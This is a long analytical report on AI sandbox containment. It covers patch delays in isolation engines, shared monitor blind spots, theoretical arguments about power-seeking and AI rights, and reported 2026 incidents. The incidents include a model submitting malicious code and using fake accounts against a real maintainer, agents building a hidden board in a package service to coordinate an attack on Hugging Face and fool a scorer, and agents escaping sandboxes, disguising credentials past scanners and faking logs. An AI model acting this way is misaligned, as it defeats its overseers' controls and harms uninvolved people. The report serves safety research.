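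Attackers have so far made little use of the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity concludes that frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders.

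That is encouraging for ordinary networks, where attackers have more flaws to choose from than they can use. It is less reassuring for a sandbox. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) observes that an attacker, unlike a defender, can concentrate its effort, and that an agent trying to get out needs only one working flaw.

### How quickly sandboxes get the fixes

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how quickly fixes reach five sandbox products for AI agents. Each product relies on an engine, the underlying software that isolates the agent's code from the host machine. For nearly all the flaws in three of the engines, the makers released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. Those same-day releases overstate the makers' speed, because they had agreed with the finders to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready. The makers of a fourth engine, gVisor,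 had shipped fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public, so anyone who kept gVisor up to date was protected before attackers could read about those flaws.

The products were much less consistent. Some adopted new versions of their engines almost immediately, but one, arrakis, had stayed on the same version for at least 471 days. It missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute the whole delay to the lack of a policy for updating the engine.

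A fix can be released and still not reach the systems that need it. Anthropic's programme reported a high-severity flaw, found with the help of AI, in Firecracker, an engine that isolates code in small virtual machines. The flaw could have helped an agent reach the host. Firecracker's makers released a fix on 7 April. In late May, at least 44 days later, the default self-hosted version of a product called e2b still used a Firecracker build without the fix, so operators who kept the default settings had not benefited from it.

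Solving this required only automatic updates, which a well-run AI company can afford, and not a better model. The problem is worse for everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that defenders need to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. Organisations with little money and old systems may be unable to do so, even as the attackers they face keep getting better.

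### Guardians built from the same models

Glasswing gave defenders Mythos Preview before it was generally available, which gave them a valuable head start against outsiders with weaker models. A developer containing its newest model has no such lead, because its most capable model is the one in the sandbox. The developer can guard that model with an older, weaker one, or with a copy that is equally capable but may have the same blind spots and aims.

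The developer has other advantages. It can give the guardian the sandbox's source code, the agent's logs and readings of the agent's internal activity, and it can shut the agent down. It can also test its boundary with ten or a hundred times the tokens it will allow the agent, and repair any flaws it finds before the agent starts. This is probably the best use of a capable model in defence, because it lets the defender act first.

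Similarity between guardian and agent even helps with this kind of testing. The calculation above assumed that the two sides find flaws independently, but copies of one model may find mostly the same flaws, so the agent would find fewer that the tests had missed. Different searchers also sometimes find the same flaws. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

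Monitoring is weaker when the monitors are similar. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, together they miss at least 5%, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot won't bring this below 5%. An agent that shares the blind spot may not know about it, but could find it by searching for actions the monitors overlook.

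A copy might also deliberately help the agent it is guarding. Agents in OpenAI's July evaluation cooperated with one another, though they were all on the same side of the boundary. A developer can reduce the risk by using guardians from different model families and by limiting a guardian's contact with the agent to reading its work. Neither measure removes the risk entirely, because different model families often have similar training data, and the agent can include a message to the guardian in its work.

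Work that improves a defensive AI system can also improve the next system it has to contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI for defence, such as tools for detecting software flaws, may speed up offence in unpredictable ways. Similarly, a model that learns to test sandboxes gains much of the knowledge it would need to escape from one.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models such a race, in which attackers and defenders of the financial system both keep improving. It finds that the attackers' initial advantage compounds over time and that structural changes to the system become more valuable the faster the attackers improve. If the same is true of sandboxes, an operator does better to remove the package connection, or put a proved layer in front of it, than to keep adding guards.

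### Law, trade and rival AIs

The economist Robin Hanson credits institutions with keeping the peace between neighbours, who mostly don't rely on locks and guards to stay safe from each other. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he extends this idea to robots. He imagines someone who has to move to another country. They would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law kept predation in check, rather than choosing one by how its people answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way.

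As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson expects both sides to gain from trade under a law that each finds acceptable. Once robots are vastly more capable, he sees people as more like retirees in a foreign country, who have few skills to sell but can live off their property. He thinks people could be safe for a long time if the robots keep the peace with them using the same law they use among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties only require the two sides to be similar enough to use them.

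This guarantee works by making robbery unprofitable. An AI that robs people weakens the law that protects it from other AIs, which may be growing as fast as it is. The restraint therefore keeps up with capability as long as no AI gets far ahead of the rest. A commenter on Hanson's essay argued that this would work only if AIs were plentiful and competed with each other, and if the law could prevent any of them from centralising power. Copies of one model might not compete with each other, even if there were many of them.

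Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. These invented payoffs illustrate the problem, with the AI's payoff first:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
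| **AI attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs could both profit from long-term trade. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, peace is worth 5 to each side and attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 4. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it.

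Greater capability could undo the arrangement. If the AI comes to need little from people, and trade adds only 0.5 to its payoff, peace is worth 3.5 to it and attack is again worth 4. An AI that is better than people at everything would still gain from trade by concentrating on what it does best, but that gain may be worth less to it than the land and energy that people use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that society should prepare to withstand and recover from harm rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. For example, they would put much of the defence against AI-written phishing emails in mail filters and browsers, so that it works whichever model wrote the email. Similarly, at a bank in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal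 took over a customer's email account. Defences like these make $H$ smaller, because actions that would once have done harm no longer do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to build such defences. But slow adoption also delays the defences, as the sandbox products with old engines show, and an escaped agent can look for the target whose defences are furthest behind. Resilience is therefore better at limiting the damage from an escape than at making an escape pointless.

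### Hume's objection

The institutional arguments assume that the weaker side still has something to offer or some way to resist. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain how people dealt with them, and that they could own no property. If AIs became vastly stronger than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures.

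Hanson would answer that the AIs still need law among themselves, but a powerful group can keep a law for its members and leave everyone else out. Hume's own historical example illustrates this. Europeans had courts and property law at home, yet he wrote that their superiority over American Indians had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice in dealing with the Indians.

Real retirees are safer than this partly because younger people expect to retire one day, and a law that let anyone rob the old would threaten them too. An AI has no prospect of becoming human. It might still respect people's property if it expected stronger AIs to succeed it and didn't want to set a precedent for taking from the weaker, but an AI that expected to remain the strongest would not have that reason.

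Some of Hanson's critics think he asks for too little. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of a world economy whose main goal was to please you. Another commenter on Hanson's essay thought that if people wanted robots to obey the law, engineers would build them to obey it. Such robots might keep respecting people's property even when nobody could force them to, but people would then be relying on the robots' disposition.

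## The objection that being able to break a guarantee is no reason to do so

The argument from growing capability shows that a system can cross a boundary, but concluding that it will requires a further claim about the system's aims. An AI agent in a sandbox could be able to get out and still not do so, just as a robot could be able to steal but respect people's property even when nobody could force it to. Similarly, a company's email administrator can usually read everyone's messages, and a more skilled one could do it with less risk of discovery, but people don't conclude that more skilled administrators read more mail.

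In the earlier notation, better modelling and searching enlarge $F(c,E)$ until it includes something in $H$. But the system still has to choose an action from that set, and the larger set also contains more harmless actions. An agent that can see ten legitimate ways to repair a program has little reason to steal the answer. Capability may even help a well-disposed system respect a boundary, because a more capable system can notice when an innocent-looking command would breach it.

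The objection doesn't restore the environmental guarantee, but people who make it can accept this, because they are relying on the system's disposition instead.

### Goals that most agents would share

The usual argument that a system able to break a guarantee would do so rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Staying on and gaining computing power would both help it win more games.

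Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. His list of convergent means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He combined this with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, a sandbox obstructs most goals an agent might have, because more resources are outside it than inside and the operator can switch the agent off.

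However, Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Someone who trusts a system's disposition can accept his claim and still argue that training counteracted the drive.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of the idea. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, knows where each action leads, and gets a reward that depends on its current state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

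To see how the proof works in a simplified case, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 18 of them, the largest reward is on a state the agent can reach only by staying on, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the assignments. By the same reasoning, if 990 of 1,000 final states lie outside a sandbox, leaving is optimal for 99% of assignments. The theorems extend this to larger environments where one choice offers a copy of every option available under another choice, plus more.

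The count gives equal weight to every assignment, including those that reward an agent for making the tests pass, for making them fail, or for some arbitrary arrangement of files. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so 99% isn't the probability that a coding agent will try to leave. Trained models also don't follow optimal policies, and they rarely have full information about where their actions lead. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved that superintelligent AIs would seek power. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing some parameter can redirect the system towards different outcomes. Their result covers more realistic systems, but it still counts possible parameters without establishing which ones training will produce.

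The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make if it were rational. He found three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He didn't find the other biases on Bostrom's list, such as a general one towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the three he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. The third bias matters for a sandbox because an agent usually has more choices outside one, but it is too slight to justify predicting that the agent will break out.

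Another philosopher, David Thorstad, raises five challenges to the leading theorems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). In his essays on instrumental convergence, he also distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, money helps people with nearly any plan, but most people don't rob banks, partly because they have other values and partly because their plans don't need that much money.

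Instrumental convergence is a reason to worry about a powerful system whose goals nobody has shaped or checked, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular trained agent is to leave its sandbox.

### An obstacle in the way of a task

Critics of environmental guarantees have a more modest reply, which is that an agent trying to finish a task will treat whatever prevents it from finishing as an obstacle, and this sometimes includes the boundary. The reply doesn't assume that the agent wants power or freedom.

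Suppose completing the task is worth $T$ to the agent. Let $p$ be its chance of completing the task within the limits, $q$ its chance if it crosses the boundary, and $\kappa$ its own reluctance to cross, measured in the same units as $T$. Leaving out the risk of punishment, it does better by crossing when

$$(q-p)\,T > \kappa.$$

With $T$ set at 100 and invented chances of success, the agent needs this much reluctance to stay inside:

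| Agent and task | Chance within the limits | Chance by crossing | Reluctance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, ordinary task | 60% | 5% | None |
| Capable agent, ordinary task | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Weak agent, no permitted solution | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| Capable agent, no permitted solution | 0% | 90% | 90 |

Language models don't literally do this calculation, but it shows where each side is right. Greater ability barely increases the temptation to break a guarantee on ordinary tasks, because it also makes a legitimate solution more likely, but when a task has no permitted solution, the temptation grows in step with ability.

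In July 2026, AISI accidentally ran a test close to the one in the bottom row. It gave several models hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that in some exercises a configuration error put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten runs with these flawed instructions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway.

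According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, after permitted methods failed, it turned to a software project that it wrongly thought was connected to the target. It submitted malicious code to the project's maintainer, a developer with no part in the test, and created fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

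Mythos 5 didn't break out of anything. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The developer's protection therefore depended largely on the model's disposition. AISI hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, and Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

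The model's reasoning during that run fits the idea that it treated the boundary as an obstacle. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Mythos 5 at first rejected one method of attack because real-world harm was "completely off the table". The model later wavered over whether it was in a simulation, then concluded that the consequences were real but continued the attack. The commentary describes the deception as a by-product of trying to complete the task.

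Other cases look similar. Anthropic noted in an April risk report that the earlier Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. In September, it assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems, and found "recklessness" in pursuing the assigned task but no goals beyond it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also seem to have acted mainly to learn how their test was scored.

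### Replaying the incident

Someone who trusts a model's dispositions can answer that these cases show how developers have trained certain models. Persisting regardless of the consequences is a habit, and a model could be just as capable without it. If so, other models in the same position should behave differently.

AISI tested this by replaying its own incident from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Long-running agents periodically summarise their work so far, and the researchers edited this summary before letting a model continue from it. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access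 produced the results of the model's actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered correctly more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. With an added section in the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit ban made a large difference, but a 12% failure rate would be unacceptable in a security boundary.

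Nine other models went through the same replay, except for the extra ban. Across all ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack or prepared to. Only Opus 5.5 never did. Most of the others sometimes attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. For some models, this gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question's wording.

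Anthropic ran its own replay from a chosen point in the same record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave when asked about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning,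 in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably.

This is a problem for anyone relying on a model's disposition, because a model can be really reluctant to harm people and still harm them if it concludes that they are part of the exercise. The same reasoning can also weaken the safeguards around the model. In the September assessment, Anthropic found that monitors reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have missed another Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's incident immediately.

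### Two kinds of zero

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios. Each scenario was a simulated hacking exercise with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and classified the main reasons models gave for not doing so.

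| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
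| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

These results are the best support for the objection. Mythos 5.1, the newer version of Mythos 5, attacked about 200 times less often. It mostly held back because it considered the attack harmful or out of scope, so the drop evidently didn't come from a loss of hacking ability.

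Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined to attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly didn't see a workable way to do it. GPT-5.5's zero therefore looks more like inability, which stops being a reason for trust as capability rises. Suppose a model is willing to attack in a share $w$ of runs and, when willing, finds a way with probability $k$. Its attack rate is then $wk$. If $w$ is 50%, raising $k$ from 2% to 90% raises the attack rate from 1% to 45%, but if $w$ is 1%, the attack rate can't exceed 1% however high $k$ is.

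In this calculation, greater ability reveals existing willingness rather than creating it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. An operator who saw only the older models' attack rates could easily have mistaken a low $k$ for a low $w$.

### Better behaved, or better at noticing

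The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The more recent Claude models did both much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether training had improved the models' alignment or their ability to recognise such tests.

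A model's overall attack rate in tests could be much lower than its rate when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well in those. If it attacks in 1% of all runs, it attacks in 10% of the runs in which it suspects nothing, and that 10% is the rate that matters in use. Nobody has shown that any of the newer models behaves like this, but the published rates don't rule it out.

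On the other hand, GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might be more careful with a developer it believed was real. Even in a simulation, though, these attacks were outside its assigned task. The researchers also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

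Anthropic is more inclined to credit training. In its September assessment, it found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test kept out of training. The result from adding exercises supports the view that developers can change the habit. The cause of the habit is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic looked for a root cause but didn't find one. It found biased reasoning in training records, but the rate didn't rise during training, which counts against the simplest version of that suspicion.

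Even if persistence comes from training, developers have a reason to keep training for it, because customers who want an agent to work for a day without help don't want one that stops at the first error message. A capable agent doesn't logically have to push past obstacles, but the agents that companies can sell are likely to do so often. It is harder to train an agent to distinguish a broken tool, which it should work around, from a limit it should respect.

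### Trust without the sandbox

If a system's disposition determines whether it crosses a boundary, its owners are no longer trusting the environment. Like unprofitability, a good disposition makes a harmful action worth less to the system than a harmless one, but it does so because the system itself counts the harm or the breach against the action, whatever the odds of getting away with it. That needn't change as the system becomes more capable, so trust in its disposition could in principle last after the sandbox fails.

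But a developer has to justify it again for each model. The 200-fold difference between two versions of Mythos means evidence about one model's disposition may be a poor guide to the next model's. Anthropic's own pre-release tests hadn't revealed how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was.

One model's results can also vary greatly between tests. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs across AISI's hundred scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of a different Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took seriously harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two tests measured different things, and the models in Anthropic's simulation took those actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Still, a disposition is supposed to carry over between settings, so a developer making a "trustworthiness argument" in a safety case would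 have to explain why 0.3% was the better guide to real use.

UK AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its hacking tests rather than rely on better dispositions. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic also wants secure environments, but says Claude should still behave well when other safeguards fail.

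The two layers aren't independent. Tightening the environment leaves more tasks without a permitted solution, and those are the tasks that most strain the agent's disposition to stay inside. A developer can reduce the strain by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. The capable agent in the earlier example, given an impossible task, needed a reluctance of 90 to stay inside. If reporting honestly that the task can't be done were worth 40 to it, a reluctance of 50 would be enough. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

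## What the containment failures of 2026 show

The largest containment failure of 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, also arose from tasks with no permitted solution. Several other failures became public during the year. In some, an agent got through a boundary that its operators had reason to think was closed, while in others the boundary was open and nobody had noticed. The agent had been instructed to get out in only one of the main cases.

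### Told to leave, and told to stay

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox after its testers told it to try, and reported the escape to an Anthropic researcher by email. The escape is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if its testers had told it to stay. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview did go beyond its instructions once it was out, posting details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such permission to leave. This difference weakens the argument in a reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi, which treats the contrast between the two incidents as a sign of each company's progress on alignment.

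OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that got around its sandbox even though it had a reason to stay inside. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. In one internal test, based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but the contest's own instructions asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

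Earlier models had given up on the posting. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later records built on the idea, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but it shows that stopping an agent doesn't retrieve what it has already sent out.

In another task, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly wrote that this was the purpose. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on its failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July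 had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. That day, its security staff found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet access but, as in the coding example, could install software through an internal package service. OpenAI assumed that this setup isolated the agents from the internet and from each other.

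OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study what happened next. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

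OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. They went from their first foothold to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30 to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

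Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

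OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had. They attacked another company partly because they misunderstood their own test, whereas the argument from growing capability is that systems become dangerous as they learn what a guarantee depends on.

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined altogether, paraphrasing its reasoning as "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. No agent in the transcripts tried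 to alert a human, and at most six considered it.

### How a package service became a meeting place

Each agent ran in its own container, but all the agents used the same package service. As Wijk and colleagues explain, the service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. It keeps copies of the packages they have fetched, so an agent looking through it could see traces of other agents. The permission that agents needed to install packages also let them create named entries in the service's store, and they could put messages in those names.

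On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left an entry asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. They later invented personal mailboxes, rules for who could change shared files, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation.

OpenAI says that agents first used the service as a board like this in May, with ordinary credentials and without exploiting a flaw. The claim that agents could not communicate with each other had therefore been false from the start. Lampson had worried about a confined program signalling to its human owner, but here the programs signalled to each other.

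Agents that share their discoveries can be much more likely to break into a system than agents that work alone. Suppose that a break-in requires three discoveries, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any particular one. A single agent makes all three one time in a million, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 0.1%. If the 1,200 agents pool their findings, the chance that the group has all three is over 99.99%. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real difference is probably smaller. But a communicating group may be able to take many actions that no member could take alone, and testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

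In the attack, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. The same agent later found a first weakness in the company's systems, a second agent confirmed it, and a third was the first to run its own commands there. Hundreds of others then divided up the work.

The board also let the group continue after its members' runs ended. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Agents also tried to find out what the scorer did after they submitted an answer, which no agent could observe because submitting ended its run. Some volunteers therefore left behind small programs that reported to the board after their runs had ended. Others ruined their own chances of passing to test an idea for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of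 similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of this alone.

Resetting the machines, as Babcock and colleagues had recommended, didn't help much against a group like this, because the agents kept their progress in the package service, outside the containers. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and erased its messages, but agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

The research model may already have learned to look for unintended channels. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when an earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded the use of improvised channels and unintended infrastructure, and that probing of the infrastructure had become more common during one training run. If the model did learn this behavior, the leaky environment had helped shape its disposition, and rebuilding the environment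 couldn't undo that.

### What the investigators could establish in six days

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably roughly accurate.

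The investigators' account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. They couldn't read most of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read it. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. They also couldn't question the research model.

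OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. In the version on METR's site, the investigators acknowledge that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

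Their evidence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's on one point. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had faked, all in small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. They and OpenAI may have looked at different records or attempts. But if agents can alter the main record of their behaviour, monitors and later investigators lose much of their evidence.

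### Tests that were open to the internet

Other developers had failures of a different kind. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) distinguishes escapes, in which an agent defeats a boundary, from misconfigurations, in which someone set the boundary up wrongly and the agent doesn't need to defeat it.

Anthropic disclosed three cases of the second kind on 30 July. It had told its models that they were attacking simulated targets offline, but an outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, where people unconnected to the test could have installed it. An internal research model behaved better, stopping when it recognised that its target was real.

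Google had a similar problem in a test that Irregular ran in May. Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice by using publicly available credentials. According to Google, Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, but only after getting in.

An internet connection can also cause trouble when its owner has opened it on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute had in the tests where Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. OpenAI disclosed in August that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in the same tests, and that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. In one, Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed online. Developers who keep their own agents separate may therefore still have to consider what other companies' agents leave exposed.

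These cases show how long a false belief about a boundary can last if nobody checks it. A weaker model that was told it was offline, and that couldn't break into anything anyway, would probably have left no evidence that the connection was live. The cases provide little evidence about whether capable agents can defeat a sound boundary.

### September's fast alarm and slow stop

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and monitoring in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced its systems' default permissions. An agent in training still got onto the internet on 20 September.

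The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the agent wasn't supposed to have internet access, but found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a supporting network service. OpenAI attributed this to a gap in its network restrictions. The agent sent at least 20 questions, and Hindustan Times reports that it asked for the capital of France in one.

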